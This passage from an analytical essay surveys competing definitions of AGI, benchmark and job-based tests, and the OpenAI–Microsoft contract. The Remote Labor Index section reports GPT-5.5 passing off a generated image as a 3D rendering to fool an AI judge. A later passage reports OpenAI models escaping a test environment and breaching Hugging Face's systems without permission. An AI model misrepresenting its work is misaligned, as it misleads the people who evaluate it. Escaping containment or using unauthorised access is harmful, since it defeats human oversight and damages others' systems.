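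Supporters can reply that a machine with general intelligence should be able to take on whatever an ordinary person can, rather than match one average individual. A person who is poor at mathematics can choose work that does not need it, but the same gap in a machine counts against the claim that its intelligence is general. This seems a fair defence of the median standard, but a weaker defence of demanding full marks on everything.

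*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises Hendrycks and colleagues for naming their comparison group precisely, but points out that they do not say whether performing well on assigned tasks is enough. A model could answer every question correctly and never start or pursue anything on its own. OpenAI's definition would exclude such a model because it refers to "highly autonomous systems".

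### Training on the tests, and other ways to mislead them

A high score is poor evidence if the system has already seen the questions. François Chollet, who created the original ARC puzzles, made a broader version of this point in 2019. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), he argued that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can increase with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. People's test scores are more informative because nobody can practise for every task a psychologist might set.

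Hendrycks and colleagues accept that companies sometimes train on material very close to the tests, and they advise evaluators to rephrase the questions or write new ones of the same kind. For this reason, their definition specifies tasks, not a fixed set of questions, and evaluators can use the best tests available at the time. But grading then depends on judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that different people can arrive at different AGI Scores. A disagreement of two or three points could decide whether a system is above 95 per cent. Burnell and colleagues prefer private questions and independent auditors, which makes the score harder to inflate but requires everyone else to trust whoever keeps the questions.

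A harder disagreement is over tools. Developers give models very long working memories, notes and search engines to make up for what the models cannot remember. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and think they make models seem more general than they are. A long working memory, for example, takes a lot of computing power and fails on tasks that depend on days or weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use and they want to measure what it can do, whatever the mechanism. But they admit that if a model can look up historical events, a history quiz tests only its ability to search. They also insist that the people used for comparison should have the same tools.

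Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much can depend on this choice. Testing the whole system makes more sense for deciding whether the public has AGI, because an assistant that reliably remembers last week's meeting is equally useful whether the memory is in its weights or in a file. The warning about long tasks still matters, and researchers can check it by running tests that last for weeks.

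Evaluators also have to decide how often a system must succeed. Google DeepMind launched a benchmark to test this kind of reliability on 24 November 2026. Its 544 prompts check whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 2026). The best models solved nearly every type of task at least once, but none of the 18 tested got through all the repetitions and variations without a mistake (Techkoll, *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test*, 2026). People make careless mistakes too, so a single error proves little, but the result suggests that a model that passes an ability test once should have to take it again.

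### Marcus's ten tasks

Marcus's other standard is the list of ten feats from his bet with Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, left out physical tasks. They describe four as what one might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. The order of their list suggests this grouping:

| Level | Tasks |
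|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventions; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Human experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
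| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. A panel of judges acceptable to both will decide. The judges will consider what is technically feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, so that AI does not fail a task merely because nobody tried it. Developers may adapt a system somewhat to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

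At odds of ten to one, the bet is attractive to Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91 per cent. But in January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance.

Forrester's complaint that parts of the list describe superintelligence is stronger than it first appears. An AI that did everything expected of ordinary adults and experts would complete six tasks and still fall short of the eight needed to win. It would need at least two from the top group, and hardly any human could do even one of those. But Marcus and Brundage agreed only that eight successes would be "strong evidence" of generality, not that fewer would show its absence. Failure would therefore be a poor reason to reject a claim of AGI.

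On the day Astra launched, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that he knew of no AI that had done any of the ten tasks. Some now look much closer. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are directly relevant to the video-game task, although those games are small and the bet covers almost any new game. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society reports that a stronger internal model produced the proof and that Astra then formalised and verified it. The proof task requires that kind of work, but the bet's amended terms suggest using 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and requiring success on all 20. The solution itself could count for the discovery task if the judges think it shifts a paradigm.

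### Hassabis's 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets the highest standard. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He proposes training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it can work out general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein had worked out by 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

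Only one person in history has passed this test, so it demands more than most people can do. Hassabis doesn't object to that, because he wants a machine to match what human brains, including Einstein's, have been shown to do. The test has an advantage over waiting for an AI to find the next great theory, because general relativity is known to be discoverable. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) observes that if AI fails to make a new breakthrough in physics, the reason could be that no simple, testable theories remain.

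Huxiu's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) considers an easier version of the test, in which a model with knowledge up to 1901 must arrive at special relativity, and predicts that it would fail. It argues that a language model's standard of what is reasonable comes from its training texts. Such a model could detect the conflict between Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's theory of light, but it would try to resolve it within the old assumptions and never give up absolute time. This may be right about some models, but Einstein also learned his physics from people who believed in absolute time, and the argument assumes the answer to the question the test is meant to settle.

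The practical difficulties are more serious. A modern model learns from an enormous amount of text, most of it written long after 1911. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes models trained only on historical text. Even the largest recalled only a modest fraction of events from before their cutoff dates. A model that weak could fail the test because it had too little training text, so its failure would not show whether a well-trained model could be creative.

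Modern knowledge can also leak in. The developers of GPT-1900, another historical model, taught it to follow instructions using answers written by a present-day language model, and those answers might contain later ideas. The examiners can also give hints, since they know the answer. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* suggests giving the system observations from before relativity together with "consistency constraints", conditions that any new theory must satisfy. But choosing the right conditions was a large part of Einstein's achievement, so a system given them would have done less than he did.

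*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to other known scientific breakthroughs, so that a verdict need not rest on one theory. Success on several would be strong evidence of scientific creativity, but it would leave most of the ten abilities unmeasured. A system that rediscovered relativity might still be unable to form long-term memories.

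## The view that AGI means doing most paid work

People who define AGI by paid work think the best test of a system is whether it can do a job, because a job requires many abilities at once. A bookkeeper has to find the right files, notice that two of them disagree, work out which is correct and check the result. A system with a serious gap, such as GPT-5's inability to store new memories, would fail at much of this work however well it scored on other abilities, so nobody has to decide how much memory should count towards a total score. Customers also judge whether the result is worth paying for, a standard that neither developers nor critics chose. And many people who ask when AGI will arrive mainly want to know how it will affect jobs and the economy.

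### The definition in OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI's Charter, first published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition affects the company's conduct because the Charter also commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 put less emphasis on AGI.

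"Highly autonomous" rules out a system that works well only while someone steers it. GPT-5.6's transfer of Basil Halperin's playlists would not count, because it was closely supervised. OpenAI doesn't say how much supervision is allowed, but a sensible reading is that the system needs no more than a competent person in the same job, since employees also get instructions, ask questions and have managers who check their work.

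"Outperform" is a stricter standard than "match", and the difference can decide whether a system qualifies. On GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, experts compare a model's work with a professional's and may call it a tie. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that one version of GPT-5.2 won or tied on 71 per cent of the tasks but won on only 50 per cent, so it reached a majority only if ties count. The Charter also leaves open whether the humans in question are average workers or the best, and whether price counts. A system might take most of the trade in logos by drawing slightly worse ones at a hundredth of the cost.

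"Most economically valuable work" is even harder to define. It could mean most tasks, most jobs, most hours or most of what employers pay for. The Charter makes no exception for physical work, so software that could do every office job might still not qualify. GDPval avoids this issue by covering only 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on computers.

Paid work also changes as machines take it over. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of human calculators, people whose job was arithmetic. When electronic calculators replaced them, they retrained for work that a calculator could not do. If the standard is always the work people do now, it becomes harder to meet each time a machine succeeds. Fixing the standard to the jobs of a particular year would prevent this, but developers could then build a system for exactly those jobs. Mazeika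 and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all current remote work, without having been fitted to it, would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs too. That seems right, and it is the best reason to treat economic performance as evidence of general intelligence.

### The Microsoft contract

For several years OpenAI and its largest backer, Microsoft, needed a definition of AGI they could apply, because their contract depended on one. Under the basic arrangement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The terms changed several times, and the evidence is better for some versions than for others.

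| Date | What would count as AGI | What depended on it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | No public test | Microsoft's licence covered "pre-AGI" technology | OpenAI's announcement |
| 2023 | Systems able to earn about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI could end parts of the agreement | Press reports of an undisclosed contract |
| October 2025 | A declaration by OpenAI, verified by experts | Payments to Microsoft, exclusive rights, access to research methods | OpenAI's announcement |
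| February 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Joint statement |
| April 2026 | No test in the published terms | Nothing in the published terms | OpenAI's announcement; the end of the clause is an inference |

The 2019 version was the simplest and the least usable. OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, and the only definition of AGI it had published was the one in its Charter. Under that definition, Microsoft could have sold a model that outperformed people at 49 per cent of valuable work but not one that did so at 51 per cent, and nobody could measure the difference.

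The profit threshold replaced or supplemented this definition in 2023. The Information reported it in December 2024 from documents OpenAI had given to investors. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the threshold as an addition to the requirement to outperform humans at most valuable work. According to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*, a model would count as AGI simply by passing $100 billion in profit. The companies have not published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

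The phrase "ability to generate" made the $100 billion test a forecast, though a sum of money looks easier to check than a share of all work. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, The Decoder reported. OpenAI projected revenue of $4 billion for 2024, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*. At that rate it would have needed 25 years to take in $100 billion, even with no costs, so someone would have had to judge what a model could earn in the future.

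Waiting for the actual profits would have removed that judgement, but it would not have shown whether OpenAI had built AGI. OpenAI could have built AGI and never made the money if a rival sold an equally able system cheaply. It could also have made the money from advertisements in a chatbot well short of AGI. The threshold makes more sense as protection for investors, who would keep their rights until OpenAI could pay them in full.

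Microsoft and OpenAI announced a non-binding memorandum in September 2025 (Microsoft, 2025), and in October they signed a new agreement that relied on expert judgment instead. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft would have access to confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, so Microsoft would lose less than before if the panel confirmed AGI.

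TechRadar pointed out that OpenAI could no longer declare AGI alone. This was a safeguard against a premature claim, which OpenAI had a financial reason to make. But the announcement did not name the experts, describe how the companies would choose them or set out the standard they would apply. The panel also could not act until OpenAI declared AGI, so it could reject an early claim but not correct a late one. The Decoder complained that the companies with the most at stake were still making the decision, which was true of the decision to start the process.

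On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and partners, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). The contract therefore still contained a definition as well as a panel. The definition may have been the $100 billion one, but neither company has confirmed that.

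Two months later the companies amended the agreement again. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The word AGI does not appear in the announcement. Willison inferred that the AGI clause no longer applied, as did the analyst Mary Jo Foley in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026). The inference is very strong for the payments but weaker for research methods, since the published terms cover only models and products. Greg Brockman's remark in September that the term no longer had its old contractual force supports the inference for both. If OpenAI had formally declared AGI in March 2026, a panel would have had to examine the evidence, but as far as the public terms show, that requirement was gone by September.

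### Testing AI on freelance projects

Mazeika and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tried to measure paid work directly. Their benchmark, the Remote Labor Index, has 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for clients on the Upwork platform. Scale AI chose freelance work because each project is self-contained and has a clear brief, a price and a finished product. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the largest took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

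An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, with instructions not to ask questions, and hands in its work. Three human judges compare it with the professional's work. They decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The judges do not require the AI to outperform the professional, so the index is more lenient on this point than the Charter.

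In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5 per cent. Almost 18 per cent of the agents' submissions had corrupted files and 36 per cent were incomplete, including videos that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic announced Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, on 9 November 2026 in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists its score as 41.3 per cent at high reasoning effort.

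Better testing conditions explain some of the increase. Brand and Burnham note that the first agents had one hour per project and little suitable software. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts until they improved. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 per cent after the testers had extended the time limit and added software, so most of the later gain probably came from better models, although the critic also helped.

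GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8 per cent in Anthropic's table, so it failed about four projects in five. Even Fable 5.2 failed nearly three in five, so no model had yet done most of this sample of paid work. That could change soon, since Fable 5.2 scored 23 percentage points higher than Fable 5.1.

Whether an agent can do "most" of the work also depends on whether projects are measured by number or by value. In the first round, Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5, 2.1 per cent against 1.7, but its projects were worth $858 and GPT-5's were worth $1,180. Manus completed 2.5 per cent of projects, which accounted for 1.2 per cent of the total price. These figures are based on a few successes, but an agent that was better at cheap projects could pass 50 per cent by number long before it did so by value.

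Human judges make the index expensive to run, so the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge. The AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 per cent, while human judges had given it 6.3 per cent. One reason is that an agent can hide bad work from a judge that does not use professional software well. When GPT-5.5 was asked for a 3D design of a bathroom, it built a malformed model and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a true rendering, so a judge had to open the 3D file to notice the problem.

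### What the index leaves out

The final projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, open-ended contracts, and jobs that require a team or contact with the client, such as project management and tutoring. They also excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and most legal work, because it contains personal information. These omissions probably make the scores higher than they would be for paid work in general. However, the researchers also left out content writing because AI could already do many of the projects, and this omission lowers the scores.

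The choice of tasks can affect the score more than the choice of model. In February 2026 the top score was 4 per cent on the Remote Labor Index and 74 per cent on GDPval, although both use experts to compare AI work with human work. GDPval tasks take about seven hours on average and mostly involve research and writing, while projects in the index take 29 hours and mostly involve images, sound, video or 3D design. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on the longer projects in the index than on the shorter ones, so length alone does not explain the gap. Someone could use GDPval to argue that AI does most digital work, or the index to argue that it does almost none.

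Brand and Burnham think that even a top score on either benchmark would not mean that AI could replace people in whole jobs, because each task comes with everything needed to do it and the requirements don't change partway through. They expect AI that scores highly to affect workers as coding agents have affected programmers, who now spend more of their time delegating and checking.

Epoch AI, the research group where Burnham works, has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. These tasks require a model to find the relevant context for itself. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in its title,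 met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One small research organisation does not represent the economy, but AI should do comparatively well at Epoch's kind of work. An employee who did two-thirds of each assignment would be much less than two-thirds as useful, because a colleague would have to find and finish the rest.

### Replacing the best AI researchers

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that benchmark designers should not choose fields by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their benchmark covers eleven fields in which they expect the most advanced models to matter most, including chip design and AI's improvement of itself, but not government or real estate.

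Some forecasters narrow the milestone to a single occupation and define it as an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers. This avoids having to decide how much different occupations, such as plumbing and accountancy, should count. There is also less reason to expect a delay between ability and use, because the developer can use the system in-house without finding customers or persuading another company to reorganise.

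This standard appeals mainly because AI that can do the research that improves AI could speed up progress towards every other standard. A forecaster who knows when this will happen therefore knows a good deal about when the other standards will be met. OpenAI expects AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within the next few years. A system that replaced researchers might not be able to teach a class or manage a building site, but it might help to build one that could.

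The ability to automate AI research is a poor definition of AGI in the ordinary sense, because AI research is easier to automate than work that depends on trust or physical skill. It takes place on computers, and many experiments give a clear numerical result. A developer could also use such a system internally for months before releasing it to the public. The standard is better suited to predicting AGI than to identifying its first release.

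It is also less precise than it sounds, because helping researchers is different from replacing them. Suppose an AI did 90 per cent of a research project instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their usual speed. The project would go ten times faster, but it could not be finished without the people. OpenAI expects humans to keep deciding what is worth doing, and a system that needed them for that would not have replaced the best researchers.

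Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would "define what that means" when the time came, rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. The Decoder objects that this lets Altman choose any performance goal he likes. The objection is fair, since forecasters cannot say whether OpenAI will meet a target it has not defined. To use the standard, they need to specify in advance which researchers the AI must replace and how much human direction it may have.

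### Whether economic effects come too late

A common objection to any economic definition is that economies change slowly. Companies take years to reorganise, and customers may be slow to trust a machine. If AGI counts as having arrived only when AI is doing most paid work, the date could fall years after the public first had a capable system. Credit for being first could also go to a later developer that was better at selling.

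This is a good objection to standards based on money earned or jobs lost, including the $100 billion threshold if it meant profits already made. It does not apply to the Charter's wording, because a system can outperform people at a job before anyone uses it for that job. Evaluators can test this by giving it the work. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent without any business having to adopt it. If tests in March showed that a model released the previous November could do most paid work, the release date would still be November.

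Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores, and they attribute this to the benchmarks. Designers often set the scale by what earlier AI could do rather than what people can do, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models for the tests. To the extent that this is right, the economy has been slow to change partly because the models were less useful than their scores suggested, and a date for AGI based on those scores would be too early.

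Employment figures are still a bad way to date AGI. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, on 2.26 million Upwork contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7 per cent in the categories most exposed to language models. This could have happened because AI could do a small part of the work and most clients used it, or because it could do much more and few clients used it. New work may also have replaced some of what was lost. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours.

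The objection still partly holds for abilities that appear only over time, such as adapting to colleagues or taking responsibility for a project after its plans change. An evaluator who wants to know whether a system can hold down a job for six months has to wait six months, as an employer would. But that is still much shorter than the years most employers might take to start using the system.

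## The view that there is no single moment of arrival

Some people think that no developer can be first to AGI, because reaching it isn't a single event. In their view, AI's abilities grow gradually and unevenly, and its effects depend on how people use it, so any date of arrival would be arbitrary. People who define AGI by tests or by paid work do think there is a threshold, though they disagree about where it is.

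### The comparison with the atomic bomb

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AGI will have no single moment of arrival in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay on their blog AI Snake Oil. OpenAI had just released o3, a model trained to search the web and use other tools as it reasoned. The economist Tyler Cowen thought o3 was AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor asked why, if AGI is so momentous, it wouldn't be obvious when someone has built it.

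They say the Manhattan Project had a real milestone because nobody could doubt that a nuclear weapon had exploded, and because its use had immediate consequences. They expect the arrival of AGI to be open to doubt and to have no immediate consequences.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that a more capable model has little immediate effect by itself. Companies have to build products around it, train staff and reorganise, and governments have to settle the rules. With electricity, computing and the internet, this took decades. Even in the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3 per cent a year and was remarkable for how long it lasted. The essay calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity is normal, so it could still transform society.

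They make a similar argument about danger. They distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is what people let it do, so they see no level of capability at which humans must lose control. This part of the argument now looks weaker. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, as Fried reports, although nobody had given them that access. The incident shows that people don't always decide how much power a model has, though it doesn't prove that humans must lose control at some level of capability.

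Narayanan and Kapoor admit one possible exception. If AI could improve itself without limit, some effects might come suddenly, and they want early warning systems for that. But they point out that a system could meet a definition of AGI and be far from improving itself, or could improve itself without meeting the definition.

Slow effects are a reason to care less about who is first. Narayanan and Kapoor think a lead of a few months is worth little, because the knowledge needed to build models spreads quickly and the benefits take decades to arrive. They may be right, but one developer could still be first, even if the lead brings little advantage. Electricity took decades to change factories, and historians can still ask which company opened the first public power station.

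### Whether anyone could recognise AGI from the model alone

Narayanan and Kapoor also more directly challenge the question of what counts as first. They say that every definition of AGI rests on a system's effects on the world, its internal workings or its behaviour in tests, and that each basis fails.

They cite OpenAI's Charter as their example of defining AGI by its effects. They consider it a "category error" to test in a laboratory whether AI outperforms people at their jobs. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. People won't allow this, so no model could do the whole job, however capable. The argument is convincing for work that depends on permission or trust, but it goes too far as a claim about work in general. The judges of the Remote Labor Index could compare an AI's animated advertisement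 with a freelancer's without any change in society.

A system's internal workings, such as whether it understands causes or plans as people do, are hard to observe. Researchers therefore test behaviour instead, and engineers build systems that pass a test without having the quality it was meant to reveal. On this view, benchmarks fail because developers can aim for the score.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can only identify AGI in retrospect. That alone does not rule out a first AGI, because people can later decide that an earlier model qualified. Greg Brockman was relying on this when he predicted that people would look back and date AGI to about the time of Astra. But if AGI is defined as whatever went on to transform the economy, and two developers release equally capable models, only the model whose developer has good products and friendly regulators will qualify. Under that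 definition, no one can say on the day of release which model was first, and the eventual answer depends partly on regulators.

### The follow-up of November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have since founded a research organisation, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) plots opinions about AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles. Many heads of AI companies score high on the first and low on the second, because they expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. People who want to fit AI into existing institutions score low on the first and high on the second. The three place themselves in the "missing" quadrant, which is high on both.

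Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. One side says superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and the other replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are slow, but think this should start a discussion about how to make them faster. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still expect people and organisations to set the pace of change.

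They also report a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to update these first results as models improve. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in the same year, so a standard based on mathematics would give a very different date for AGI than one based on running a research project.

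### How uneven ability splits the milestone

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains why the differences between definitions used to matter less. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a preschooler to that of a high-school student and then a PhD graduate, it would have met most definitions at about the same time. Instead, it has become superhuman at some things while remaining poor at others.

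In a hypothetical example of this effect, a developer releases one model a year, and evaluators compare each model on five kinds of work with people who do that work for a living. The figures are the percentage of those people the model outperforms.

| Task | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Writing software | 90 | 95 | 97 | 98 |
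| Drafting contracts | 45 | 65 | 80 | 90 |
| Keeping accounts | 20 | 35 | 60 | 75 |
| Learning a client's habits over months | 1 | 2 | 10 | 55 |
| **Average** | **51** | **59** | **69** | **83** |

In the first year, the model is better than nearly every mathematician but worse than a new recruit at getting to know a client. If AGI means an average score above 50, it arrives that year. If it means beating the typical professional at most of the tasks, it arrives in year 2, when the model passes 50 on a third task, and if it means beating them at all of the tasks, it arrives in year 4.

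A rival's models might be equally good at every task, scoring 45 on each in year 2 and 60 in year 3. The rival would meet all three definitions in year 3, because the definitions are equivalent when a model scores the same on every task. It would be first by the strictest definition, a year ahead of the original developer, whose average is higher. The original developer would still be first by the other two, so people who agree on every number in the table could disagree about who won.

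Real models have gaps of this kind, though the gaps can close. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor noted that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel, a trivial task for a person. According to Fried, OpenAI's launch video for Astra showed the model booking a tennis court while it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game, though a demonstration doesn't establish that it can do this reliably.

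Toner compares AGI to a cloud. From far away, the term was useful for indicating a direction, because AI systems could then do only one narrow thing, such as filtering spam, and were far from meeting any definition. Today's best systems are inside the cloud, meeting some definitions and falling well short of others. She notes that serious people said AGI had arrived in April 2025, in December 2025 and in February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

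Agreeing on a list of tasks would not end the dispute either. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* points out that researchers also disagree about what intelligence and generality are, so they could accept the scores in such a table but still deny that it measures the right thing.

### Altman's and Amodei's objections to the word

Some of the people racing to build AGI say they dislike the term. In the summer of 2025, Sam Altman called it "not a super-useful term" on CNBC, according to Fortune (2025). He later suggested on the Big Technology Podcast that AGI might already have arrived and said "we never defined that" (Windows Central), although OpenAI's Charter does define it.

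A few days before the launch of Astra, Altman reportedly told another podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and "like an irrelevant marketing term". The quotations come from *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI model. The post is a weak source and does not name the podcast, but the quotations are consistent with what Altman had said before. Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" the same week, but his view may be similar to Altman's. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report quoted by Siegler.

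Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that he dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence" and has "always thought of it as a marketing term", according to *AI companies are sick of their favorite buzzword*. The researcher Mark Gubrud reportedly coined it in 1997, the article says, long before anyone had such a product to market. Amodei's complaint therefore fits how companies use the term now better than it fits the term's origin.

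Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which he uses to make his predictions more precise. Narayanan and Kapoor quote two parts of his definition. The first lists abilities: proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and writing difficult software from scratch. The second lists things the system does in the world, such as acting on the internet, giving directions to people, ordering materials and directing experiments. They object that the second list describes what people permit. If two developers trained equally able models and only one developer let its model order laboratory supplies, only that model would fully meet the definition. An evaluator could avoid this problem by asking what a model could do if it had access. The second list also partly describes ability, since using a computer well is an ability.

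Neither man's dislike of the word is evidence that there is no threshold, because a poorly defined term needs a better definition. Both also have reasons to drop a term that lets outsiders hold them to a promise. Companies likewise have reasons to declare AGI early, and Narayanan and Kapoor mention the effect on valuations, market share and recruitment.

### Why people draw lines anyway

Contracts, laws and bets that depend on AGI need a yes-or-no answer to whether it has arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a company's declaration of AGI would not be "an actionable event", but at the time, such a declaration could have changed what OpenAI owed Microsoft. The two companies have since dropped AGI from their published terms, so the claim is more accurate now.

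A threshold can be useful without marking a sudden change. A voting age works because it is easy to check, even though people don't become wise enough to vote overnight. A written standard for AGI could work the same way. It would be partly arbitrary, but people could use it to identify the first system to meet it.

The boundary can also be vague and still have clear cases on both sides, just as noon is day and midnight is night even though there is no exact minute when night falls. AlphaGo was clearly not AGI, but a system that could learn any office job as quickly as a good recruit, and then do it better, would satisfy nearly everyone who defines AGI by what a system can do. So claims about AGI can be plainly wrong, even if many are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

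Some systems are clearly not AGI and others would clearly qualify, but these clear cases settle who was first only if one developer passes through the whole range of disputed cases before a rival enters it. That has not happened. Serious people have called models AGI since April 2025 and still disagreed in December 2026, so the disputed period has already lasted about 20 months. OpenAI and Anthropic are so close that small differences in where someone draws the line can change which one counts as first. This, more than slow economic effects or careless use of the word, is why the question of who was first has no answer without a stated definition of AGI.

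The best remedy is to replace the one milestone with several narrower ones. Toner suggests naming whichever change one actually expects to matter:

- AI that fully automates AI research, which could make progress explosive
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause permanent job losses
- AI that no longer needs people for energy or chips, and could therefore do without them
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration

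For some of these milestones, it would be hard to say who got there first. There is no accepted test for consciousness, and an AI that supplied its own energy and chips would depend on a whole industry, so it would be hard to credit to one developer.

OpenAI already uses a narrower threshold of this kind. Its safety policy has a "critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fried reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release for more safety testing after seeing that the model might reach that level, then limited the model's most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Brockman's remark about AGI had no comparable effect on who could use the model.

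## When a model counts as released to the public

People who agree on a definition of AGI can still disagree about who released it first, because developers usually make models available in stages. Even a few days between stages can matter. Fried noted that Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their main models in the week of Astra's launch.

### From training to download

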